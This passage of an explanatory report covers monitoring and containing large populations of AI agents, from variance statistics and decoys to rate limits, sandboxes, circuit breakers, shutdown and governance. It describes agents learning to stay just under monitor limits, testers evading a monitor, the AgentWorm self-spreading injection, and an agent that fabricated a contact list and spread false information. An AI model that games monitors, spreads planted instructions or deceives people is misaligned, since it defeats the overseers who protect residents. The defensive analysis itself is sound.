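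Groups running on the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Weak agents may therefore be more likely to form the kind of herd this score misses. The score also becomes harder to calculate as the number of agents grows. Ten agents with two possible actions each have 1,024 joint states, far more than a short record can cover, so Riedl examined pairs and triplets in the more detailed tests. A building with 300 agents has about 4.5 million triplets. A high score also does not distinguish a cartel from a well-run team.

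### Variance, correlation and recovery time

Correlated behaviour is easier to detect in the agents' total activity than by comparing pairs of agents. An overseer can divide the variance of total activity by the variance it would have if the agents were independent. This ratio is 1 + (n − 1)·r, by the correlation formula given earlier. For 10,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.00002 would raise it from 1 to 1.2. With a thousand separate readings, the overseer could estimate the variance to within about 9%, which is precise enough to detect that increase.

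People's behaviour is also correlated. Residents come home at similar times and turn on their heating in the same cold weather, so the overseer has to subtract the normal pattern for the hour, season and temperature. The overseer also can't use the ratio to detect a shared trigger that has yet to occur. The German inverters, for example, would have looked independent until the grid reached 50.2 hertz.

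Other statistics might show that a population is approaching a collapse. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review, explains the theory of "critical slowing down". Near a tipping point, the forces that return a system to normal weaken, so it takes longer to recover from each disturbance. Successive readings become more alike and the variance grows. A simple model shows how quickly this happens:

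x_t+1 = a·x_t + noise

Here x is the distance from normal, and a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. The value of a is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between one reading and the next. If a is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step, and the variance of x is 1.3 times the variance of the noise. If a is 0.9, halving takes about seven steps, and the ratio of the variances is 5.3. If a is 0.99, halving takes 69 steps, and the ratio is 50.

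The same equation describes faults that spread between agents. If each faulty agent passes its fault to R others and then recovers, and new faults keep arriving at a steady rate, the equation's *a* equals the reproduction number R. An overseer could estimate how close R is to 1 by watching the number of faulty agents rise and fall, without planting test faults. If R were 0.8, a thousand rounds of readings would be enough to estimate R to within about 0.04. But the overseer would have to recognise faulty agents and know roughly how long each round lasts.

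There is little evidence that such warnings work for AI agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) measured the autocorrelation of population size in simulated communities of language-model agents. It was higher than in ordinary communities in two conditions where the researchers had removed a value such as benevolence from the agents (0.993 and 0.989). This compares different kinds of community, but a test of the warning would have to show that autocorrelation rose within a particular community early enough for someone to act before it collapsed.

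Early warning signals have had mixed results in natural systems. A bee colony is a close parallel to a group of small AI agents, since thousands of simple agents together regulate the temperature of their hive. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for one such signal. It also cites a 2012 study that found early warnings before a lake changed state, later work that found such signals of limited use in lake data, and a study of false alarms about sea ice.

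Early warnings may fail because observers measure the wrong quantity. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows mathematically that fluctuations in the stable parts of a system can hide the signal until the system is very close to the tipping point. For example, the building's total power use might look normal when its booking service is about to fail under repeated requests. Steady variance therefore doesn't prove that a system is safe, though rising variance is still a reason to investigate. An overseer who can see only one manufacturer's devices has even less information. *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations* (2026) examines this problem.

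### Network telescopes and decoys

All these methods need data from inside the system, which its owners may refuse to share. Researchers measured the Mirai botnet largely from outside, with a network telescope, which is a block of internet addresses that no device uses. Almost all traffic that arrives there is therefore stray or hostile.

Antonakakis and colleagues used a network telescope that covered 4.7 million addresses, or about one in 900 of all IPv4 addresses. Mirai looked for new victims at random, so an infected device that tried ten addresses a second would hit the telescope about every minute and a half. Mirai's messages were also easy to recognise, because a number that most software chooses at random always matched the target's address. Such a match would happen by chance only once in about 4.3 billion messages. The researchers could therefore follow the botnet's growth without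 access to the infected devices.

They also set up decoys, computers that posed as vulnerable devices. The telescope showed how far Mirai had spread, and the decoys let Mirai install itself so that the researchers could collect and compare its versions. Both tools have limits. A telescope detects only software that contacts addresses more or less at random, so it would have missed most of Kimwolf's spread, which happened between devices inside the same home.

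Agents usually find each other through directories, shared files and contact lists, so decoys meant for agents would have to be placed there. A building could list a few decoy agents that read incoming messages but cannot act on them or pass them on. No resident's agent would need to contact a decoy, so a message telling a decoy to do something would deserve attention. An operator could also leave a fake password in a shared file store. The password would open nothing and no task would require it, so any attempt to use it would raise an alarm.

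Suppose three of the 300 agents in a directory are decoys, and an agent with a self-spreading instruction sends it to 20 others at random. The chance that it reaches at least one decoy is about 18%. Once ten agents have each sent it to 20 others, the chance is about 87%. Real agents mostly contact those they already know, so decoys would receive the instruction less often than this unless they were placed where agents tend to look.

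Decoys would also protect the residents' privacy, since they record only what others send them. But a message to a decoy is weaker evidence of a problem when it comes from an agent than from a camera. A camera has no reason to contact a decoy, but an agent might do so while exploring the directory for a harmless task. Decoys would also miss a group of agents that communicate only with each other.

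### Monitors that share the agents' errors

Many of these methods end with a language model that reads the suspicious records. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) object that a supervising model works much like the agents it watches, so it can inherit their biases or get drawn into the same feedback loops. Several supervisors may also come to agree and fail together.

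Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, both monitors miss 1% of harmful cases. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second monitor catches less than half of the cases the first one misses.

Anderson recommends always running a monitor on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family. Developers usually choose a different model but rarely a different family. The advice seems sensible, because an input that misleads one model may not mislead another, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments on shared models described earlier suggest that changing the supplier may help less than a buyer would expect, because models from rival companies often behave alike.

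Ma and colleagues also found that a monitor from a different model family can work better on some agents' models than on others. Their language-model monitors were versions of Google's Gemma 4, and the agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one monitor's score varied by up to 0.38 depending on which model it was watching. An operator who changes the agents' model would therefore have to test the monitor again, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed.

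Bisconti and colleagues call for different kinds of oversight signal and for separate authority among supervisors. Persuasive wording does not affect a count of requests or an electricity meter reading, and errors in these measurements have little to do with a language model's errors. In Ma and colleagues' tests, statistical detectors trained on labelled mistakes were more accurate than language-model detectors, more consistent across the agents' models, and cost about a hundredth as much to run. These results only partly support non-language signals, because the statistical detectors used numbers derived from the agents' text as well as simple counts. They were also trained on mistakes from the same five models used in the test.

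Meters and counts can't show why something happened. A sudden rise in requests might come from an attack, a software update or a football final, and somebody has to read the records to find out. But a language model's mistake can't stop a meter from setting off the alarm.

### Agents that stay just under a limit

A fixed limit works only if agents do not adapt to it. If a monitor flags any agent that sends more than 20 requests a minute, agents that do better by sending many requests may settle at 19. Training or trial and error can lead them there without any intent to deceive. Anderson warns that adding a language model to grade behaviour does not solve this. As long as the unwanted behaviour earns a high reward, agents are under pressure to do it more subtly. Anderson thinks some of this pressure may remain even if developers avoid training agents directly against a monitor.

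Limiting the group as well as each agent can catch some behaviour that no single agent shows. If 300 agents each send 19 requests a minute, they can all stay within their individual limits while sending 5,700 in total. A cap on the total would catch this, whatever the agents had learned about their individual limits.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest hiding the details of monitoring from the agents, and watching trends as well as fixed limits. An overseer who watches trends would notice a population whose requests rise by 5% every week long before it reached a cap. The overseer could also pick a new limit at random each day, say between 80 and 120. An agent that keeps its activity at 99 to stay under a fixed limit of 100 would then exceed the limit on nearly half of all days. But a harmless agent with a steady activity of 85 would also exceed it on one day in eight, so varying the limit would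 cause more false alarms.

No experiment discussed here compares hidden limits with known ones, or changing limits with fixed ones. The closest evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, who had six people attack their monitor for two months. The testers could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped their requests, and they made more than 100,000 attempts. The exercise exposed weaknesses that the researchers then worked to correct. The monitor still caught 82% of the sessions in which testers tried to mislead it, so it did not depend entirely on secrecy.

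The monitor also became more likely to flag a harmful request as related activity built up across sessions. Testers often reused variants of earlier attempts, even under new account names, and the monitor could compare them. An agent or attacker that probes for a limit by trial and error may produce a similar series of attempts, but a monitor can detect the pattern only if it keeps a record of them. Brown and colleagues caution that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

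Residents and outside experts cannot check a monitoring rule that is kept secret. A building's manager could publish what the monitor measures and who reads the results, and keep only the current limits private. Residents could then object to intrusive monitoring without the agents learning exactly how far they can go.

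## Limiting the damage when detection comes late

An operator often learns that something is wrong before finding out which agent is responsible. OpenAI's staff saw unusual traffic and an overloaded file store weeks before they understood that agents were working together. Some controls limit the damage even when the responsible agent is unknown, because they act on every agent, a whole household or a shared channel.

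Finding the hijacked agent may not be enough to limit the damage. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that when a hijacked agent posts a false price where others can read it, healthy agents spread the effect by reacting correctly to what they see. Stopping the spread requires controls on the channel that carries the price as well as on the hijacked agent.

### Fewer contacts

In the earlier example of a spreading fault, every agent had 20 contacts and each contact took on the fault with probability 6%, so the reproduction number R was 1.2. If the operator limits each agent to 15 contacts, then

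R = 15 × 0.06 = 0.9

A single fault now affects ten agents on average and dies out. With 20 contacts, it had about a 31% chance of growing into a large outbreak. Making agents harder to fool works equally well, because spread depends only on the number of contacts multiplied by the chance that each contact passes on the fault. Keeping 20 contacts but lowering that chance to 4.5% also gives an average of 0.9 new faults per affected agent.

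Cutting each agent's contacts from 20 to 15 also makes it harder for agents to get help. A building with 300 agents would lose 750 of its 3,000 links. Suppose a charging agent needs to swap its slot, and each contact has a 10% chance of being able to help. The agent would fail to find a swap about 12% of the time with 20 contacts and about 21% of the time with 15, so more cars would be left uncharged in the morning.

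The least-used contacts are the natural choice for an operator to cut, but how much this helps depends on how the fault travels. If it travels with ordinary messages, and the five least-used contacts carry only 5% of them, cutting those five lowers R only to 1.14. Lowering R to 0.9 would mean giving up a quarter of the agents' messages. But if the fault is a planted instruction that makes an agent write to everyone it can reach, it spreads through the least-used contacts as much as through busy ones. Cutting the least-used contacts then reduces the spread as much as cutting busy ones would, and blocks few ordinary messages.

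A contact limit that stops one fault from spreading may not stop another. If all the agents run on one model and a planted instruction passes to each contact with probability 30%, 15 contacts per agent give an R of 4.5, and the operator would have to cut each agent to three contacts to bring R below 1. Experiments have yet to confirm these calculations on real networks of agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models agent failures as an epidemic, tested only a single handoff between agents and states that its proposed defences still need experiments.

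### Rate limits and longer waits

A rate limit caps how many requests an agent or a group can make in a given time. It usually works alongside a retry rule that makes an agent wait longer after each failure, typically twice as long. The waits also need to vary randomly between agents. If 1,000 agents lose a service at once and all wait one, two and then four seconds, they retry together after one, three and seven seconds, and each wave may overload the service again.

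Some agents still use fixed waits. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, reports that nanobot waits exactly one, two and four seconds, and that Agent-Zero waits 1.5 seconds each time. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents on small models, has built-in waits that double and vary at random, so cheap devices can use the better method too.

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 conversations at once and made the main language-model service fail, so that all of them switched to a backup with a strict rate limit. Retries at fixed intervals kept the backup over its limit and permanently locked out all the conversations. Using increasingly long, partly random waits between retries solved the problem.

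*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that sits between agents and the service they share. The program limits simultaneous requests, tracks the service's rate limits and handles retries for all of them. In tests with 10 to 50 simulated agents, 73 to 100% of agents failed without the program and 0 to 18% failed with it. When the program only limited simultaneous requests, nine of 11 agents still failed. When it did everything except handle retries, seven failed.

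The comparison overstates the program's benefit, because the simulated agents were simple scripts that gave up at the first serious error. The results also varied between tests of the same situation, with the full program losing 18% of the 11 agents in one and none in another. Still, Agyemang and colleagues had earlier lost three of 11 real coding agents running on one account, and they believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the losses.

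Limiting each agent's retries does not protect a service when everything fails at once. If each request allows three retries, the service can receive four times its normal number of requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a retry budget, which caps retries as a share of all traffic. With a 10% budget, retries increase the load by at most about a tenth. The paper also warns that retries can repeat actions that should happen only once. If an order goes through but the confirmation is lost, a purchasing agent might place the order again.

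The service has to enforce these limits itself, because an agent that writes its own programs, as Anthropic's agents did for their job queue, can ignore any wait its designers intended. Even this can fail if devices respond to a refusal by sending requests more often, as Netgear's routers did.

### Separate networks and declared connections

Separating devices and agents from one another limits how far a fault can spread. A household can put its TV box on a different network from its door lock, and an office can give each agent its own passwords and files. A standard called Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2019, automates part of this. A device gives the local network the web address of a file written by its manufacturer. The file lists the connections the device needs, and the router blocks the rest.

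A camera may need to contact only its maker's server. If Mirai infected such a camera, a router using MUD would block its attempts to log in to random addresses, even if nobody had noticed the infection, so the camera could neither infect others nor join an attack. The US standards institute NIST has demonstrated MUD on home and small-business networks, but there seem to be no figures on how many infections it has prevented in ordinary homes. Few manufacturers publish MUD files.

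MUD also depends on the manufacturer's honesty and continued interest. The company that built the XCPE botnet into its TV boxes could have listed the botnet's servers as necessary. When a company abandons a product, the product's MUD file may go out of date or disappear. A short list also works far better for a camera than for an agent that may need to visit any shop on the internet.

Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for agents. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and the system would grant it only the programs and data that role requires. Agents that run code could contact agents that hold data only through a monitored gateway. The proposal is untested, and it shares a weakness with MUD. A messaging agent must be able to contact the lock agent, so a planted request to open the door would travel along a permitted link.

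Stricter isolation has worked well in at least one test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes AgentWorm, an attack on unmodified OpenClaw agents in a closed laboratory. A single message made an agent write instructions into its startup file, follow them after a restart, and pass them on to agents it met. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. When the agents ran in throwaway sandboxes, which kept them from changing the permanent files, the full chain of infection never succeeded.

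A filter that blocked only the harmful command was less effective because the agent could still keep the instructions and pass them on, and might do harm later if its owner gave it more permissions. The sandbox removed this danger but also makes it harder for an agent to remember useful things, such as its owner's preferences. The trials followed chains of at most five steps, so they do not show how a large population would behave.

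### Permissions that expire

An operator can make all permissions expire after a set time and require agents to renew them. If permissions last an hour, an agent hijacked at a random moment loses access after half an hour on average, unless it renews. Expiry also deals with forgotten agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when an operator stops a supervising agent, the agents it assigned work to may keep running. With one-hour permissions, they would stop within the hour.

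When an agent's permission expires, any work in progress has to stop. An agent that checks its permission only at the start of a task could continue for days after losing it. Renewal also has to require a real check, such as whether the owner still uses the agent or whether its software has changed. Without one, a hijacked agent can renew as easily as a healthy one, and owners may approve renewals without thinking.

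The certificates that computers use to prove their identity already expire, and this can cause widespread failures when many copies expire at once. In December 2018, a certificate with the same end date in every copy of Ericsson's network software expired, cutting off mobile data for tens of millions of people in Britain for most of a day.

An operator can reduce this risk by staggering when permissions expire and letting agents renew them well before then. If 100,000 agents renew hourly at random times, the renewal service handles about 28 requests a second. No one seems to have published a test of expiring permissions on a population of AI agents.

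### Quarantine by internet providers

An internet provider can often see that a household is sending hostile traffic without knowing which device is sending it. The provider can then quarantine the whole connection, so that the customer can reach little more than a page explaining the problem and how to fix it.

Between November 2017 and April 2018, researchers and a European provider tested this by randomly assigning 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups.

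| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine with instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email with instructions | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email was no better than doing nothing. Many infections ended without help, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. But quarantine clearly shortened them, even though the provider could not tell customers which device was infected and many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of them ran a virus scanner on their computer, which could not remove Mirai from a camera. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment, only five showed signs of infection again in the following five months.

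Some malware is harder to remove. In *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022) followed 228 customers with QSnatch, which infects storage devices, survives a restart and blocks updates. About 30% still had it after 180 days. The provider had only emailed these customers, so the effect of quarantine is unknown, but the result shows that a provider may have to choose between a very long quarantine and reconnecting an infected home.

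Quarantine also harms the people it cuts off. Eighteen of the 97 earlier customers complained that they could not work. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* adds that quarantine works but is costly for providers.

Nobody seems to have tested it on homes full of AI agents, where it would probably do more harm and catch less. An agent that relies on a remote model to run the heating would lose access to that model. A hijacked agent that spends its owner's money sends traffic much like a healthy agent's, so the provider would have no reason to act.

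### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or slows activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. In the US stock market, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. The market closes for the day if the fall reaches 20%. The rule works even if no one knows who is selling or why.

The market reached the 7% limit four times in March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The market never reached the 13% limit on those days. On three of the four, however, it closed below the level at which trading had stopped, with losses of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12%, since a halt gives people time to think but does not remove their reasons for selling.

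The prospect of a halt may even hasten the fall it is meant to interrupt, because traders who expect the market to close may rush to sell first. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. With one, prices swung more widely and trading surged as prices approached the limit, which made a halt more likely. Market data supported these predictions.

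In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes if prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day if they fell 7%. Prices hit both limits on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise prices and added to volatility. The gap of only two percentage points between the limits probably made this worse, because anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell before the market closed. The United States had a similar problem on 27 October 1997. After a half-hour halt at a 4.5% fall, prices dropped to 7.2% below the previous close and triggered the next limit.

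Evidence from March 2020 points against the magnet effect. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. But three of those halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, leaving traders little time to react to an approaching limit. The magnet effect therefore seems real but not inevitable, and probably depends on how long traders can see the limit coming and how far away the next one is. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that a halt triggered by volatility instead of the price level would weaken the effect.

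If charging agents can see that their garage is close to a power limit, they could also rush to start before the limit stops them. Keeping the current limit private, as the previous section suggested, would make this harder, but no published experiment seems to have looked for this kind of rush, called a magnet effect, among AI agents.

The program that Agyemang and colleagues tested includes a simple circuit breaker. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, it refuses all requests for ten seconds, then lets one through. If that request succeeds, normal service resumes. Removing both the breaker and a rule that gradually slowed the agents led to the loss of only one of 11 agents, so the test provides little evidence that breakers themselves help. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which examines academic designs for AI trading agents, found no description of a kill switch outside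 the agents' own control.

### Remote shutdown and recall

When nothing else works, a manufacturer can recall its products or switch them off remotely. Recalls are slow when devices are cheap and owners see no fault in them. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017) reports that the Chinese company Hangzhou Xiongmai planned to recall 4.3 million cameras from the US market after the 2016 attack on Dyn. The paper describes it as impractical for customer service to contact every owner.

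Remote shutdown is faster than a recall. In December 2016 Samsung said that US owners had returned about 93% of their Galaxy Note 7 phones, whose batteries could catch fire. It then released an update that stopped the remaining phones from charging. The carrier Verizon at first refused to distribute the update, because some customers had no other phone to use in an emergency. Both companies had a reasonable case, even though the danger was clear and Samsung knew which phones were affected.

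An operator who doesn't know which agents are at fault would have to switch off many healthy ones, and might still miss some of the work already under way. Tomašev and colleagues argue that stopping an agent requires a record of every task it has passed on, so that the operator can stop those too. They also want a safe way to restart agents if the alarm proves false. No published study has tested either idea on a large population. Bans on agents have tended to come late. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that the operators of AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, banned an agent running on OpenAI's o3 only after it had spread false information for months.

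### Graded and staggered responses

A protective rule that every agent shares can cause a simultaneous shutdown, as Germany's 50.2-hertz rule for solar inverters could have done. Suppose 10,000 car chargers draw 7 kilowatts each, or 70 megawatts in total, from a local grid that can supply only 65. If every charger stops when the load passes 65 megawatts, the grid loses 70 megawatts of demand to correct an excess of 5. If all the chargers restart once the load has fallen, the overload returns.

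The operator could instead divide the chargers into ten groups and stop one group at a time. After the first group stops, the load is 63 megawatts and the other 9,000 cars continue charging. If the groups take turns stopping for 15 minutes, each car loses 15 minutes of charging in every two and a half hours, which few owners would notice.

A response can also grow stronger in steps. South Korea's stock exchange first restricts automated trading, then halts the whole market only if prices keep falling, in stages set at drops of 8%, 15% and 20% (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The exchange used both measures on 28 July 2026, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports another halt the next day. For teams of coding agents, *SPOQ* (2026) recommends a warning when spending reaches 80%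 of a limit, slower work at 90% and a stop at 100%. Tomašev and colleagues would start by charging more for transactions or slowing the busiest agents, and would pause all non-essential activity only as a last step. Someone has to decide beforehand which agents are essential, because there will be no time to ask 20,000 households during an emergency.

Gradual responses work better for overloads than for faults that spread between agents. If R is 1.2 and each round of spread takes a minute, the number of newly affected agents grows about fifteenfold during a 15-minute escalation. An operator could instead block messages between agents immediately while leaving their basic functions running, so that heating would hold a safe temperature and locks would still accept keys. These fallback settings also need to vary between devices, or thousands of heat pumps could switch to the same setting in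 the same minute.

No published test seems to compare a graded shutdown of AI agents with an abrupt one, or to measure how much either harms people who rely on the agents. Restarting the agents is also risky because the conditions that caused the trouble may remain. OpenAI's agents had a new message board by the evening after tests resumed. An operator could restart 5% of the agents, watch them for a few rounds and release the rest in stages. This would limit a second outbreak even if no one had found the cause of the first.

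## Who can see the whole and who can act on it

Every method of monitoring or containment needs somebody with the right records or the power to stop an agent. In a block where residents buy their own agents, one company may hold the records while another has the power, and for some methods nobody has either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts groups of agents by how much authority they have in common. It distinguishes three levels:

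- singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent
- federated governance, where several organisations run agents under rules they have all accepted
- open environments, where agents deal with strangers and no authority covers them all

A group of agents can move to another level without anyone noticing. A company may build a customer-service agent to talk to people, but once a customer sends their own agent, the company is dealing with software it does not govern. The Gradient Institute wrote its framework for organisations and left out dealings between two consumers' agents, so applying it to an apartment block goes somewhat beyond its intended scope.

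### One faulty agent at each level

Suppose a software update makes the charging agent in flat 12 misread its owner's calendar. Every night it books four charger slots, uses one, and releases the others too late for anyone else. Each booking looks reasonable in the agent's own log because it matches the calendar as the agent read it.

If the building's manager supplies all 300 agents, the manager has every log and the booking calendar. The manager can identify flat 12 by counting unused bookings, then use the agent's records to trace those bookings to the misread entry. The manager can suspend the agent, cancel its bookings and restore the previous software in every flat. The manager can use all the methods described in earlier sections, provided they have been set up.

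Full access does not guarantee quick action, though. A single operator runs AI Village, the public experiment mentioned in the previous section. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that found it took it as proof that the list existed. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. OpenAI also governed every agent on its message boards and owned the file store they used.

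Now suppose the residents choose their own agents and accept the garage's rules when they register. The garage operator sees every booking but not why an agent made it. The company that supplies flat 12's agent can read the agent's reasoning but can't see its competitors' agents. The operator can suspend flat 12's account, but only the supplier can fix the software. If another supplier's agents have the same fault, that supplier may have to find it on its own.

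Nobody at this level can read all the logs in one place or roll every agent back to an earlier version. Testing the whole group in advance is also difficult, because no supplier can put its competitors' agents in its own laboratory. Tracing works only if the companies agree to pass on the same tracing number and combine their records afterwards. The Gradient Institute suggests that each company cryptographically sign its part of the record. Others could then detect later changes, although a signature doesn't prove that the recorded action took place. Limits on the shared channel still work, because the garage can enforce a booking cap, a random delay or a circuit breaker on any agent, whoever made it.

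Mistakes also become harder to undo. In one of the Gradient Institute's invented cases, a buyer allows a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then notices the error and lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If one organization governed both agents, the buyer could cancel the order, but here the seller has a valid deal and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period before deals become final would give the buyer time to step in.

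Finally, suppose flat 12's agent starts swapping charger slots with agents across the city through a public message board. Some of those agents run on their owners' computers and have no supplier to contact. The board's host sees the messages, each charging company sees its own bookings, and nobody can list all the agents involved. Without a list, an overseer cannot draw a random sample, calculate the variance of total demand or limit how many contacts each agent has.

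The remaining options are mostly self-defence. A charging company can limit requests to its own service, refuse flat 12's agent or set up decoys. The owner can switch the agent off, and the internet provider can disconnect the flat. But a citywide halt would need many companies to act together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no standards body has brought such companies together to plan one, and that a company that triggered a halt might not be legally protected against claims for the interruption.

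A system with many owners can still have an overseer, as the electricity grid shows. Thousands of companies make and install the devices on a grid, but the grid operator can measure frequency and load across all of them. This let governments order changes to German inverters and require random delays in British car chargers. Message boards and online marketplaces often have an operator too, but few have a regulator with similar powers over everything that connects to them.

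### Agent identities and registries

The most common proposal for the two higher levels is to give every agent an identity tied to a responsible party. An issuer would check who owns the agent and give the agent a signed digital credential. When the agent contacted a service, it would show the credential and use a secret key to prove the credential was its own. The service could then check the issuer's signature. The garage could use the identity to find out whom to contact about flat 12's agent, but not to detect that the agent was faulty.

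The technical standards for such credentials are mature, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, but there is no widely trusted issuer. Websites once had a similar problem with the certificates that secure their connections. Let's Encrypt, a free and automatic issuer, largely solved it, but nobody has the standing or funding to do the same for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central service that everyone checks. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months. Frequent renewal would also make every household agent depend on the issuer's service staying online.

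Standards bodies are working on parts of this. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how existing methods for identifying users and granting permissions could apply to agents. The paper is an early step towards guidance rather than a standard. It invites comments and may lead to a demonstration project. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a working group on Web Bot Auth, a way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. Organisations can already sign their own agents' requests, but an agent that doesn't sign can still visit any site that doesn't require a signature.

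Identification of agents has advanced furthest in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026 and lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced similar services at about the same time. A payment network can require agents to be identified because it can refuse to move the money, but nobody has that kind of control over access to the internet as a whole.

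A registry is a directory where people or agents can look up an agent, its abilities and sometimes its owner or reputation. Several small ones exist, and agents in AI Village have added themselves to public directories built for agents. MIT's Project NANDA is building a larger one, in which many institutions would report an agent's accuracy, punctuality and past incidents.

Reputation scores are easy to manipulate if one owner can register many agents and have them praise one another. Linking each agent to a verified owner would expose this, but checking identity documents or phone numbers for millions of owners is expensive. Even honest reports can produce misleading scores, because language models that combine them tend to give praise too much weight. The Gradient Institute found no working reputation system that dealt with both problems.

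A related weakness is that many public directories of tools, the programs that agents call on for particular jobs, have no reviewer who could remove a bad tool. Research by the UK AI Security Institute found that the share of tools with signs of AI authorship on one common type of server rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A tool written by an AI may still work well.

### Incident reports and pooled statistics

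Collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor record failures only after they become public. They therefore contain dramatic cases but miss the subtle faults that companies find internally, which would be more useful for preventing future failures. Companies have little reason to publish these faults, because doing so may damage their reputation. The double-booking in flat 12, for example, would almost certainly go unrecorded.

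Companies under federated governance could make reporting a condition of taking part. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a central hub for each market that would collect reports of incidents and known weaknesses. Only approved human overseers and monitoring programs could read them, so that attackers couldn't use them to find targets. The restriction makes sense for unfixed flaws, but it would keep residents from learning which agents fail most often.

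Pooled statistics could reveal a fault before any single company noticed it. Suppose ten companies each run 2,000 agents in a city, and one kind of booking error normally happens twice a month across all of them. One month, every company sees one case. Each company expects 0.2 cases a month, so it would see at least one by chance in about 18% of months and would probably ignore a single case. The combined total is ten cases instead of the expected two, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about one in 20,000 months.

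Companies can pool such counts without handing over customers' records. In a 2025 trial by Swift, which runs a messaging network for banks, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. The trial is good evidence that competitors will cooperate when fraud costs them all money. Makers of household agents may have less to gain, since much of the harm from a crowded garage or an overloaded service falls on residents. Pooling counts across different companies' agents is still mostly a proposal.

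### What law has done for connected devices

Laws on insecure devices, which took legislators years to pass, suggest what law might do for agents. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied since 29 April 2024. It bars manufacturers of connected consumer products from giving every unit the same default password. They must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a company can comply by stating a very short one.

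There seems to be no public study of how many infections the British law has prevented. The Kimwolf botnet grew after the law took effect, but it spread worldwide and did not need passwords, so its growth is weak evidence about whether the ban on default passwords works. The law covers a smart speaker and the software it needs, but not an agent that someone downloads onto a laptop. It also exempts car chargers, which have their own regulations. Its three requirements do not include a new check when an agent's behaviour changes after sale.

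The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. This duty also covers products they sold before that date. From 11 December 2027, new products will have to be secure by design, and manufacturers will have to fix flaws for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for less time. The duty to fix flaws should help with abandoned devices, at least while the manufacturer stays in business. It is too early to judge the effect of the reporting duty, and the main duties have not begun.

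The EU law covers hardware, software, and a manufacturer's own remote service if the product needs that service to work. A thermostat and the cloud agent it depends on would therefore count as one product if both came from the same manufacturer. An agent sold purely as an online service mostly falls outside the law, as does free software that nobody supplies commercially. A household could have two agents that do the same job, with only one of them covered.

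Changes after sale are harder to classify. The EU law treats a product as substantially modified if a change affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. A company that sells a product modified this way takes on the manufacturer's duties. An owner who adds a skill to an agent at home is not selling anything, and an agent that behaves differently because of something in its memory may not legally count as modified.

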